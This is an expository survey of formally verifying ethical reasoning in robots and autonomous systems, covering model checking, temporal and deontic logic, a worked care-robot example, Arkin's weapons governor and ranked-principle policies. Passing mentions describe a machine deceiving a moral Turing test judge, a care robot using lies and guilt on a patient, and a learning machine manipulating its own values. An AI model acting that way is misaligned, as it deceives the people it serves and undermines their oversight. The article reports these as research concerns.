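# Formal verification of ethical behaviour in machines: what it can assure in practice

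## Ethical machines, formal verification and assurance

Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that take ethics into account when choosing what to do. In formal verification, an older discipline, computer scientists use mathematics or logic to prove that a system, as described, satisfies a precisely stated property. Since the mid-2010s, a fairly small group of researchers has combined the two. They write down the ethical rules a machine should follow, describe its decision-making mathematically, and prove that its decisions obey the rules in every situation the description covers.

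Researchers use formal verification because testing covers only a sample of the situations a machine could face. An uncrewed aircraft looking for somewhere to make an emergency landing, or a robot helping a patient at home, will meet combinations of circumstances that no test team tried. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, also argue that engineers already demand high standards of verification for safety-critical systems, and that values a community treats as moral are important enough to deserve the same. How much such a proof shows about a machine in use is harder to establish, and depends on exactly what was proved.

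### Four kinds of machine

Almost any machine has some ethical effect, so the field needs a way to specify which machines it means. The usual classification comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An *ethical impact agent* is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine, for example, has fixed checks to make sure it hands over the right amount of money, but it never weighs one principle against another. An *explicit ethical agent* processes ethical information about its situation and works out a resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is fictional, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical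 agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that one machine can be of several kinds, and that the difference between implicit and explicit ethics may sometimes be a matter of degree. Designers still have to choose between the two. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, prefer implicit ethics wherever it is feasible, because the builders can then evaluate the machine's moral choices during construction and give assurances about them. Factory robots can seriously injure people, so for decades they were kept in segregated spaces that only trained staff may enter, but a care robot has no such space. Dennis and Slavkovik see explicit ethics as the only option where the surroundings are too unpredictable or too complex to settle everything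 in advance.

A machine with explicit ethics needs an ethical reasoner, the component that compares the available options on ethical grounds. One form is an ethical governor, which can veto what the rest of the machine proposes. Most of the verification work concerns the ethical reasoner.

### Stated rules and learned ethics

A machine reasoner can get its ethics from rules that people write (the top-down approach) or from examples of good and bad judgement (the bottom-up approach). *Black Box Deployed* (2025) gives MedEthEx, an adviser on medical dilemmas, as a top-down example. MedEthEx applies the principles of beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy and justice, and a reader can trace each recommendation back through the inferences that produced it. Delphi takes the bottom-up approach and, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), predicts moral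 judgements using 1.7 million human annotations.

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) collects the familiar criticisms of both approaches. Fixed rules adapt badly to situations their designers did not foresee, and learned judgement lacks a transparent justification. Some recent designs try to keep the rules but make them less rigid. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), for instance, replaces the strict division into allowed and forbidden actions with rules over degrees of ethical risk.

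The lack of a readable justification is the more serious problem for a verifier. A proof about stated rules can draw on decades of work on verifying programs that manipulate symbols. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) expect at best probabilistic results for a purely learned reasoner, resting on strong assumptions, and suggest testing as the fallback.

A useful middle ground is for a machine to learn explicit ethical rules. GenEth, which Dennis and Fisher surveyed in 2018, learns a principle that people can read from the verdicts of professional ethicists. Each option has a score for each ethical feature, such as privacy or patient safety, and the principle is a set of inequalities on the differences between two options' scores. Under such a principle, an option that is much worse for privacy may still be preferable if it is slightly better for safety.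 In one case study with a simulated Nao robot, the inequalities divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns by trial and reward and also learns an explicit theory of moral reasons. Once a machine has learned explicit rules, existing verification techniques apply to them as they would to rules that a person wrote.

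### What formal verification establishes

In engineering, verification means "establishing that the system under construction conforms to the specified requirements", the definition Dennis and Fisher use in their 2024 paper. Formal verification does this by checking mathematically that a formal model satisfies a property. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system or, in some cases, the program itself, and the property is a statement in a formal language. The calculation does not include the physical machine, with its motors and cameras.

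The oldest technique is deductive proof. The verifier describes the system as a logical formula ψ and the property as another formula φ, then derives "ψ implies φ" from axioms and rules of inference. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, that from the 1960s onwards this worked for small programs, but the work was manual and tedious, a short program could need a long proof, and large programs were infeasible to verify.

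Model checking replaces the proof with a search. Clarke and Emerson proposed it in the early 1980s, and Queille and Sifakis independently arrived at essentially the same method. The formal model, M, is now a graph with a finite set of states and arrows for the steps that can lead from one state to the next. A program explores the graph exhaustively and determines whether M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. If M does not satisfy φ, most model checkers print a counterexample, which is a run of the system that ends in or loops through the violation. Clarke remarks that some people use model checking for this feature alone.

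Checking every state a system can reach is difficult because of state explosion. A system with *n* components running side by side, each with *m* states, can have up to *m* to the power *n* states, so ten components with ten states each can give ten billion. Much of the research since the 1980s has gone into searching a system's state graph without listing every state. Verifiers also simplify the formal model by leaving out detail they judge inessential, though they may misjudge what can be left out.

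A third technique is to model check the program itself. Ordinary model checking examines an abstract formal model of the software, which somebody has to build and which may differ from the code. Checking the program directly avoids that source of error. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, write the machine's decision-maker as a BDI agent, a program that expresses its decisions in terms of beliefs (the information it holds), desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing now). Their tool, AJPF, runs this program in a modified Java virtual machine that explores every possible execution, branching wherever an input could have different values. This is feasible because high-level decisions involve few distinct alternatives. The agent receives alerts such as "threshold reached" instead of exact sensor readings, and leaves fine movement to a conventional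 control system.

Failed proofs have also been useful. In one example, Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite agent would, under suitable conditions, always return to its path after a fault. The attempt failed and exposed several bugs, including one where a message arriving at the wrong moment could leave the satellite trying to move to two places at once.

### "Always", "eventually" and a care robot

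Rules about behaviour concern what happens over time, so verifiers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always", written G or □, means that a statement holds at every moment of a run from now on. "Eventually", written F or ◊, means that it holds at some moment, now or later. A safety property, such as "always not bad", requires that nothing bad happens. A liveness property, such as "eventually goal", requires that something good happens. The operators can be combined, so G(request ⇒ F answer) means that every request eventually gets an answer.

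An invented care robot is enough to show how a check works. It reminds a patient to take medicine, and it has four states.

| State | What happens | Dose due? | Calling nurse? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | The robot waits for the next dose time | no | no | Idle; Remind |
| Remind | The robot asks the patient to take the dose | yes | no | Idle (patient takes it); Wait (patient answers "later"); Call (patient refuses) |
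| Wait | The robot holds off for ten minutes | yes | no | Remind |
| Call | The robot calls the nurse, who takes over | yes | yes | Idle |

Suppose the patient's family want some privacy for her and ask that the robot never call the nurse about her unless a dose is due. The rule is G(calling ⇒ due). The model checker checks all four states and reports that the rule holds, because the robot calls the nurse only in Call, where a dose is due.

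Now suppose the doctor asks that no missed dose go unnoticed. Whenever a dose is due, eventually either it must no longer be due or the robot must call the nurse. The formula is G(due ⇒ F(¬due ∨ calling)), where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". This rule fails, and the counterexample is a run that starts in Idle and then alternates between Remind and Wait forever. If the patient answers "later" every time, he never takes the medicine and the robot never calls the nurse. A tester who watched this for an afternoon could still think the next reminder might work, but the model checker can show that the rule fails by finding the loop.

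To fix this, the robot can count the "later" replies and treat the third as a refusal. The formal model then needs three versions of Remind and two of Wait, so its four states become seven, a very mild case of state explosion. The doctor's rule holds in the new model: within five steps of the first reminder, the patient has taken the dose or the robot is calling the nurse.

Real cases are larger but have the same structure. *The Fridge Door is Open* describes a check of this kind on the control rules of the Care-O-bot, a domestic robotic assistant, using temporal properties about the robot's behaviours and their priorities.

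### Verification, validation and the assurance case

The doctor may still be unhappy with the repaired robot, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A different robot that waited a week before calling the nurse would satisfy the same formula. Verification cannot catch this delay, because the robot meets the stated requirement. Validation is the separate activity of checking that the requirement is the right one.

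In the 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home whose reasoner applied an ethical principle and rejected the action its developers wanted. It used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which an action with good and bad consequences is permissible only if, among other things, no bad consequence is the means to a good one. The developers wanted the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everybody if there was a fire in the dark. They had given the lights a value of −1, because electricity is a resource, and people's safety a value of +10. Although the total was positive, the reasoner classified the evacuation as impermissible because people needed the lights to leave, which made a consequence with negative value a means to their safety.

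This can happen even when the reasoner's code is correct. The developers had not fully understood what the principle required once they had assigned a small cost to electricity. They could not agree on a fix, so they left the example out of their first publication on the system. Dennis and Fisher use it to argue against the idea that a system is correct by construction once its stakeholders have read and approved the rules. The example is strong because specialists missed the problem even though the formal description was only a few lines long.

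Deciding whether to put a machine into service takes more than a proof. The decision usually rests on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. Fisher and colleagues describe certification, a related process, as a negotiation with a legal authority in which the applicant supplies evidence for a safety argument. They see a verified agent as one item of that evidence. They also point out that safety arguments for aircraft usually just assume that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe, whereas a verifier can examine the choices when a program makes them. The assurance case for the care robot would need the proof and much other evidence, such as the doctor's agreement on a deadline and trials of whether the robot can tell "later" from "no".

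### The three conditions of a proof

Clarke lists three main components of a model checker: a language for the specification, a way of encoding the system, and a procedure that searches. Each can let the user down, and so every result in this field has a conditional form. *If the rules express what people meant, if the formal model describes the machine, and if the tool is sound, then the machine obeys the rules.*

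The smart home failed on the *rules condition*. So, less dramatically, did the doctor's formula without a deadline.

The *model condition* covers both the machine and its surroundings, including people. In the care robot's formal model, the patient always answers by taking the dose, postponing it or refusing it. The model doesn't include an unconscious patient, so a real robot in that situation might wait indefinitely for a reply even though the proof is valid. Checking the program itself narrows the gap between model and reality on the software side, but the verifier must still decide which perceptions can reach the program. Fisher and colleagues accept that no formal model of the world will ever be precise, so they prove only that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad, and leave the accuracy of its beliefs to other methods. The gap can be wide in practice.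 Dennis and Slavkovik report a case in which verifiers modelled a robot on a five-by-five grid and computed the probability that it would rescue a person from danger. Experiments with robots gave very different figures, in large part because the modelled environment differed from the experimental one.

The *tool condition* is that the checker reports success only when the formal model satisfies the property. A checker whose search skipped the arrow from Remind to Wait would have missed the original care robot's endless loop and reported success.

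If a verified machine breaks one of its rules, at least one of these conditions was false. The proof does not show how likely each condition is to hold. Evidence for that has to come from examining the rules with the people they affect, comparing the formal model with the real machine, and checking the tool independently.

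## Choosing which part of the system to verify

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, think that formally verifying a complete, complex system is probably unrealistic, but that verifiers can prove properties of its core parts. In machine ethics, verifiers usually choose the ethical reasoner. Whether that is a good choice depends on the argument for verifying ethical reasoning at all, and on where in the machine the designers have put the reasoner.

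### The argument for verifying ethical reasoning

In their 2018 paper, Dennis and Fisher extend the demand for strict verification from safety-critical systems to moral values. Their case for model checking an ethical reasoner depends on two further premises. First, designers cannot simply tell a machine to maximise human well-being, so they have to write ethical rules, which become complex enough for people to get wrong. Second, a model checker can check an ethical reasoner exhaustively, provided that its designers built it with verification in mind.

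Few people would dispute that verification should be strict, but strict verification need not mean formal proof. Charisi and colleagues name aircraft autopilots as the gold standard, with safety measured in accidents per mile flown. They ask whether other autonomous systems can reach that standard, or need to, since a mistake on the road may kill nobody while a fault in the air can kill hundreds of people.

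The demand for verification can also reasonably extend from safety to values such as privacy. Dennis and Fisher remark that people tolerate a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but will be less tolerant of a system that violates their privacy without explanation. Verification needs a requirement to check against, however. Robot safety standards supply some requirements for safety. BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, identifies issues that need an ethical decision but doesn't prescribe the decision. Before anyone can verify that a machine respects privacy, someone must therefore state what privacy requires of it.

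Good evidence supports the claim about complexity. GenEth's 13 regions came from a fairly simple case study, in which a robot chose between six actions such as charging itself and reminding a patient to take medicine. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Asimov's three laws. They attached a numerical penalty to each predicted violation, with the largest for harm to a human. Nallur points out that a typo that is still valid code could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

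A model checker is well suited to finding errors of that kind, where the code departs from the rule, but people can also write down the wrong rule. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* lists three kinds of property left to prove once stakeholders have signed off the rules. The first is that the reasoner always chooses the least bad option according to its rules. The second is a sanity check, such as a legal limit or an overriding safety concern that must hold whatever the rules imply. The third, scenario probing, is that the reasoner makes the choice people consider correct in a particular setting. Sanity checks can expose a bad rule as well as bad code. For example, an attempt to prove that the smart home always permits evacuation in a fire would have failed.

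Exhaustive checking is feasible because the inputs to an ethical reasoner can be very simple. Suppose it compares three options, each of which may violate any of five principles. Each option then has 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of violations, and three options together have 32³ = 32,768, which a computer can check quickly. But with ten principles and four options there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, which are no longer easy to check one by one. Nallur notes that Dennis and colleagues took four days to verify four properties of an ethical agent for uncrewed aircraft in 2016.

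Nallur also objects that this verification assumed a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. The objection about plans is mistaken. In one check Dennis describes, the verifiers varied the available plans and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in. The objection about context is fairer, because the proof assumes one ethical policy and people may want a different policy in different circumstances.

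### Testing, imitation and expert review

An alternative to proof is to run the machine in a range of scenarios and check its choices. In coverage-driven testing, a program generates the scenarios and steers later tests towards situations that earlier ones missed. Charisi and colleagues write that testing is less exhaustive than formal proof but can cover many more scenarios. This is possible because a proof covers every case in a narrow formal model, whereas a test can include real sensors, motors and people.

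But a test needs an expected answer, and researchers in machine ethics often test with dilemmas. Nallur lists four. In the trolley problem, the choice is whether to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and into one. In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to sacrifice itself for an object without knowing how much its owner values the object. In the lying dilemma, a healthcare robot could use lies and guilt to get a patient to exercise. In cake or death, a machine that learns its values might manipulate them to avoid a hard choice. A robot could give acceptable answers to all four and still mishandle an ordinary request to keep something private. Nallur expects engineers to keep using dilemmas anyway, because nobody has proposed another objective benchmark.

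In a moral Turing test, a judge questions a person and a machine about moral matters, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. The recent debate began with a 2000 article by Colin Allen and colleagues. According to *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test*, Allen took imitation to be the core of the test, as in Turing's original. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that imitation is not enough to evaluate a machine's ethics. A machine might pass by deceiving the judge or reach a presentable answer by poor reasoning. The test could even reward a machine for copying human failings it could have avoided.

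Arnold and Scheutz propose verification as a better standard. They use the term to mean that designers make the system transparent and base its decisions on explicitly represented norms. This is broader than model checking. They argue for building reasoners that people can inspect, and formal proof is only one way to verify them.

Charisi and colleagues describe a more modest version, the ethical Turing test, which GenEth's developers proposed. The machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Comparing choices is better than relying on a judge's impression, but it still covers only the dilemmas that someone thought to include.

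Expert reviewers can judge whether the rules are good, which a proof cannot do. They are much worse than a proof at working out what the rules imply in thousands of combinations of circumstances, so it makes sense to use both. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used formal verification, simulation-based testing and physical experiments to check a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. The researchers used results from one method to improve the models or requirements for another. Farrell and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine such results into an overall level of confidence.

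### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

Suppose a driverless car goes over a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) points out that not everyone would call that the correct decision. If people cannot agree on the right answer, a verifier can seem to have nothing to check.

The usual reply is that a verifier checks conformity to a declared policy. Dennis defines an ethical reasoner as a mathematical function, which can be written as

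ER(situation, ethical encoding, available actions) = recommended or allowed actions.

The ethical encoding, the set of rules or values that somebody has written down, is one of the inputs to verification, so "correct" always means correct relative to an encoding. The car must go over the cliff if the policy is to minimise deaths, but must stay on the road if the policy is never to sacrifice a passenger. A model checker can verify the car's reasoner against either policy, and the verifier need not decide which policy is right.

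A government can declare such a policy. Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry announced plans for basic ethical rules for driverless cars. Under these rules, a car should always damage property rather than injure people, and it must not classify people by characteristics such as age or size. A verifier could turn these rules into properties. One property is that the car never chooses an option it believes will injure someone if it believes another option will only damage property. Another is that changing only a person's age in the input never changes the car's choice. These properties don't settle what the car should do when every option injures someone, but a verifier can search for such gaps before the car is on the road.

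The reply is sound, but proving that a machine follows a bad policy only shows that it will reliably do the wrong thing. The objection also overstates how central dilemmas are. Dennis and Fisher expect that in most everyday situations at most one ethical feature will be at stake, and people can often agree on what the machine should do.

### The case against building ethical reasoners

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise the more basic objection that nobody has given a good reason to build machines that reason about ethics. If the aim is to stop machines hurting people, engineers already have ways to do that. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider these safety measures, and argue that ethics covers much more than safety. If the worry is that a complex machine is unpredictable, people can restrict where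 they use it. The designers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, may not have known what move it would make next, but this was harmless because it could only play Go.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works on matters of life and death, but the human operator still makes the decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on commercialising robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, which would leave academics free to study the issues.

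Much of this is good engineering advice, and it is close to Dennis and Slavkovik's preference for implicit ethics wherever feasible. It is less convincing for a robot in someone's home. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the example of an elderly person asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. But the robot will either fetch the wine or not, and if it contains no ethical reasoning, its designers have already made the decision. Dennis and Fisher suggest a compromise in a similar case, where a home-support robot checks that a smoker knows the risks and, if so, lets them smoke in peace.

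A verifier can check any of these rules, whoever chose them. Even a machine with no moral role can have ethical requirements. A system like Corti, for example, might be required never to cancel an ambulance without the operator's decision. The objection is a good reason to give machines fewer ethical decisions, but not to leave the rest unverified.

### Ethics throughout the controller

Designers who want explicit ethics have to decide where in the system to put it, and this largely determines what a verifier can prove. Dennis distinguishes global ethical systems, where every decision is an ethical decision, from constraint-based systems, where a separate component guides or limits the rest of the machine.

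In a global system, the ethics is spread through the whole controller. A proof could in principle cover everything the machine decides, and no other component could bypass the ethics. But the verifier has to model route planning, speech recognition and anything else that affects a choice, and may have to redo the work when any of it changes. For a realistic robot, the verifier will have to simplify or omit a lot, and the proof will not cover the details lost this way. Since the ethics could be anywhere in the controller, it is also hard to tell whether a simplification removed something ethically important.

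### A governor that vetoes

A governor is a much smaller component to verify. Researchers generally credit the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, who designed a governor for autonomous weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as a bolt-on component between the robot's controller and its actuators. The group named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within set bounds. The governor evaluates any lethal action the controller proposes before the robot carries it out.

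It does this in two stages. Evidential reasoning turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, for example that the target is near a medical facility. Constraint application then uses these statements to test the action against prohibitions and obligations, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the robot has authority to use lethal force, the procedure is:

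1. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it does not fire.
2. If any active prohibition applies, it does not fire.
3. If no active obligation requires it to fire, it does not fire.
4. Otherwise, the governor searches for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to neutralise the target with little collateral damage. The robot fires only if the governor finds a proportionate combination.

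One prohibition, which protects cultural property, applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. On its own, this rule doesn't protect a landmark near a target that the robot has failed to identify. Step 1 covers that case, provided that it uses the same test of identification as the prohibition. Arkin and colleagues evaluated their prototype in simulated scenarios, but the procedure is simple enough that a verifier could hope to prove G(fire ⇒ ¬landmark nearby).

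Such a proof would be about the statements that evidential reasoning produces. If the robot mistakes a museum for a barracks, "landmark nearby" may be false inside the governor, and the robot can then fire on the museum without breaking the proven rule. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate target discrimination, with measures of uncertainty. They acknowledge that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but believed that machines could eventually do better than people. Dennis and Fisher add that the case studies supplied the necessary information in advance as part of the scenario.

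Proportionality has a similar problem. A verifier could prove that the robot never fires until the governor has estimated the collateral damage, but Nallur argues that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. The verifier must separately establish that no command can reach the weapon without passing through the governor. It was unclear whether anyone would use the design, and Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know the US Department of Defense's intentions.

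Vetoes are a further problem for machines that have duties to act. When Arkin's governor blocks an action, it substitutes an acceptable alternative or does nothing, and the design treats doing nothing as permissible. This is plausible for a weapon about to fire. In a care robot, a governor that blocked every call to the nurse would never violate the patient's privacy, but the patient might go without medicine. A verifier can prove that a governor prevents certain actions, but to prove that the machine eventually does what it should, it must also know which options the controller will propose.

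*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) partly addresses this by requiring the governor to notify the robot's planning system and the operator whenever it intervenes. A verifier could prove that a notification always follows a veto, but the proof would not cover whether the planner then finds an acceptable option.

### An arbiter with separate evidence

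Dennis and Fisher propose an ethical arbiter, to which the rest of the machine sends its options. Several separate modules each assess the options for one ethical feature, such as safety, privacy or dignity, and send their assessments to the arbiter in logical or numerical form. The arbiter then uses these assessments to compare the options and returns the result.

The modules are separate because different features need different methods. A simulator, like the one in Winfield's consequence engine, can predict whether a robot will collide with someone but is little help in judging whether an action undermines a person's autonomy. The arbiter should be declarative, meaning that its program states the logic of the choice and leaves the order of computation to the programming language. Declarative programs are easier to inspect and generally easier to verify.

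A verifier can try to prove that, whatever evidence the modules supply, the arbiter chooses the least bad option under its policy. An arbiter that ranks options also avoids the governor's problem of vetoing everything, and a verifier can prove that it always returns an option if it receives at least one. As with a governor, the proof does not cover the accuracy of the evidence, but the verifier can now examine each module by whatever method suits that module.

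Farrell and colleagues describe how to connect the results by giving each component a specification of the form "if these assumptions hold, this guarantee holds". A safety module might guarantee that it labels every option that would injure someone. The arbiter would assume the labels are right and guarantee never to choose a labelled option when an unlabelled one is available. Together, the guarantees imply that the arbiter never chooses an injurious option if it has a harmless one.

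The safety module will sometimes be wrong, and an arbiter can make this worse. Suppose the module fails to label one harmful option in a hundred, and its errors are independent. If the robot has ten options and all are harmful, the chance that the module misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A correct arbiter will then pick an unlabelled option because it looks best, even if it is the most harmful of the ten. The machine can therefore make serious mistakes much more often than the module's error rate suggests.

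People can also give the machine false information. Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that choosing correctly in a well-formed moral problem is necessary but not sufficient for moral behaviour, because people may trick the machine into acting unethically even in a simple setting.

A governor is a good choice if the prohibitions are clear and doing nothing is acceptable, while a machine with duties to act needs an arbiter or something like it. Either way, the verifier gets a strong result about a small component that relies on other components for its evidence. Dennis and Fisher admit that their architecture does not by itself solve any of the practical challenges they identify. They also found that the systems they surveyed either gathered evidence by very simple methods or were given it ready-made, so the component that the proof depends on most has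 had comparatively little research.

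## Writing ethical requirements in a formal language

Whichever component a verifier checks, someone has to write down the ethical requirements it should meet. Researchers have mostly used ranked principles, deontic logic, or rules with exceptions. A single duty is enough to compare them: if a person falls, the robot should call for help unless the person refuses.

In the temporal logic used earlier for the care robot, this duty becomes G((fallen ∧ ¬refuses) ⇒ F calling). A model checker can work with this formula, but like the doctor's rule about missed doses, the formula sets no deadline. It also puts no condition on what happens after a refusal, so a robot that ignores every refusal and calls anyway satisfies it. If a person refuses while bleeding heavily, many people would want to weigh the refusal against the danger, and the formula provides no way to do that.

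### Ranked principles

An *ethical policy* is a finite set of ethical principles with a total order based on how bad it is to violate each one. The order is total, meaning that for any two principles, either violating one is worse or they rank equally. Dennis and colleagues used such a policy for their uncrewed aircraft.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives a recent version as a short C program, part of a wider proposal for training AI systems. Each principle has a numerical priority and a yes-or-no test of whether an option violates it. To compare two options, the program counts how many of the highest-priority principles each one violates. If the counts differ, it chooses the option with fewer violations and ignores the lower priorities. If they are equal, it moves down to the next priority.

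Their example list puts protection of life at 100 and respect for autonomy at 70. The care robot's designers could take these two and add their own principle, at 60, that the robot should not leave a fallen person without help.

| Situation after a fall | Calling violates | Not calling violates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal, no danger to life | nothing | help (60) | call |
| Refusal, no danger to life | autonomy (70) | help (60) | don't call |
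| Refusal, life in danger | autonomy (70) | life (100), help (60) | call |

The policy needs no explicit "unless they refuse" clause, because ranking autonomy above help already implies that exception. Ranking life above autonomy implies the exception to that exception. Drechsler and Plump consider deriving exceptions this way a main advantage of the scheme. In their example, an attacker asks where someone is, and the program ranks lying above telling the truth although the policy contains no rule about justified lies. It still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness.

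The disadvantage is that designers can't adjust one case without affecting others. Some designers will reject the last row of the table, because they think a competent adult may refuse an ambulance even at the risk of death. To change that result, they would have to rank autonomy above life, and the new order would apply to every other decision the robot makes.

A strict ranking also lets one grave violation outweigh any number of lesser ones. Suppose option A endangers a life (100) and violates nothing else. Option B causes serious harm (90), overrides someone's autonomy (70), manipulates them (60), lies to them (50), discloses private information (40) and breaks a commitment (30). The program chooses B because it has no violation at level 100. If the program added the priorities as weights, A would score 100 and B would score 340, and the program would choose A for its lower total. Drechsler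 and Plump state that the numbers give only an order, and that 100 is not "twice as valuable" as 50.

Another problem is that the yes-or-no tests record whether an option violates a principle, not how many people it affects. Endangering fifty lives counts as one violation at level 100, the same as endangering one. If the robot must choose between endangering one person and telling a lie, or endangering fifty and telling no lie, the options tie at level 100, so the program compares them on truthfulness and selects the one that endangers fifty. Drechsler and Plump accept that later versions may need thresholds, uncertainty or partial orders.

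Designers can also mark a principle as hard. The program then rejects any option that violates it, provided another option violates no hard principle. Drechsler and Plump mark non-discrimination as hard, and their example is a discriminatory option that would avoid a minor inconvenience. But their program tests for violations of hard principles before it applies priorities, so it would also reject a discriminatory option that was the only way to save a life.

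If two options have the same number of violations at every level, the policy is *underdetermined* for that situation. Drechsler and Plump want the program to report this instead of choosing arbitrarily. A person can then decide, the designers can add a principle, or the machine can use a non-ethical criterion such as cost. If the care robot's designers had left out the principle about fallen people, the robot would produce such a report when someone fell, was in no danger and did not refuse, because neither calling nor staying silent would violate any principle. Designers could learn from the report that a duty is missing, but a robot already in operation would still need a default action while someone is lying on the floor.

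The basic scheme compares options at a single moment, so it has no deadlines either. Drechsler and Plump sketch a remedy that attaches a temporal formula to each priority, in the style of the Property Specification Language, a notation from chip design. One of their examples requires assistance soon after the machine detects a threat to life. It uses the operator next_a, which strictly requires assistance at *every* step of the time window, whereas next_e requires it at some step. The two names differ by one letter and are easy to confuse, and the mistake could turn a reasonable duty into one that the machine fails whenever help arrives a step late.

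### Why "ought" is not "always"

Deontic logic has operators for duties. In its standard form, Oφ means that φ is obligatory. An act φ is forbidden if its negation is obligatory (O¬φ), and permitted (Pφ) if it is not forbidden.

Without these operators, the formula G stay can't express "the car ought to stay in its lane". *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) gives two reasons. If G stay is true, the car stays in its lane, so reading G as "ought" would mean that whatever ought to happen does happen. And once the car has left its lane, G stay contradicts the facts. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the designers can't use the logic to work out what the car should do next. An earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020), gives the example of a car that ought to stay behind a slower one because overtaking risks a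 head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, it acquires a new duty to get back into its lane.

A verifier who only wants to know whether the car stays in its lane doesn't need deontic logic. They can check the property G stay (the car always stays in its lane), and the "ought" is the reason for checking it. They can also write the fallback duty by hand, as G(overtaking ⇒ F back in lane), which means that whenever the car overtakes, it eventually returns to its lane. Deontic logic is more useful when designers want to derive such duties instead of listing them, or when they need to express permissions, such as "the ambulance may leave the motorway early", which differs in meaning from both "it will" and "it can".

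Standard deontic logic has well-known paradoxes, and logicians have proposed many alternatives. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework that automates a wide range of deontic logics designed to handle violated duties.

### Obligations for driverless cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use *dominance act utilitarianism*, a logic by the philosopher John Horty in which obligations come from the values of possible futures. The logic represents the future as a tree that branches wherever an agent acts or a chance event occurs. Each action rules out some branches, and each complete future has a numerical value. An action is optimal unless some other action is better whatever the other agents do.

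| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [α *cstit*: A] | α sees to it that A: A holds in every future that α's action leaves open |
| [α *dstit*: A] | α deliberately sees to it that A: as above, and A could have turned out false |
| ⊙[α *cstit*: A] | α ought to see to it that A: every optimal action guarantees A |
| ⊙([α *cstit*: A] / B) | α ought to see to it that A, on condition B: the comparison covers only futures where B holds |

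The robot's duty at the moment of a fall is then ⊙([robot *cstit*: F calling] / ¬refuses). Whether the robot has this duty depends on the values of the possible futures, not on writing the formula. Suppose that, when there is no refusal, futures in which the robot calls are worth between 8 and 10 and futures in which it never calls are worth between 0 and 6. The worst result of calling is better than the best result of not calling, so calling is the only optimal action and the robot ought to call.

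If a person sometimes gets up unaided, and this future is worth 9, then neither action is better in every case. Both are therefore optimal and the obligation disappears, however unlikely the person is to get up unaided. This is a serious weakness in a logic used for a care robot. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later proposed a different logic, Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, for agents that operate in uncertain environments.

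Obligations in Horty's logic can also lapse unexpectedly. A robot may have an obligation now to ensure that it calls at the next moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that this guarantees a duty to call when that moment comes only if the robot acts optimally now. After a bad choice, the best remaining action may no longer include the call.

As a case study, they formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division. It has six rules for driverless cars:

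1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
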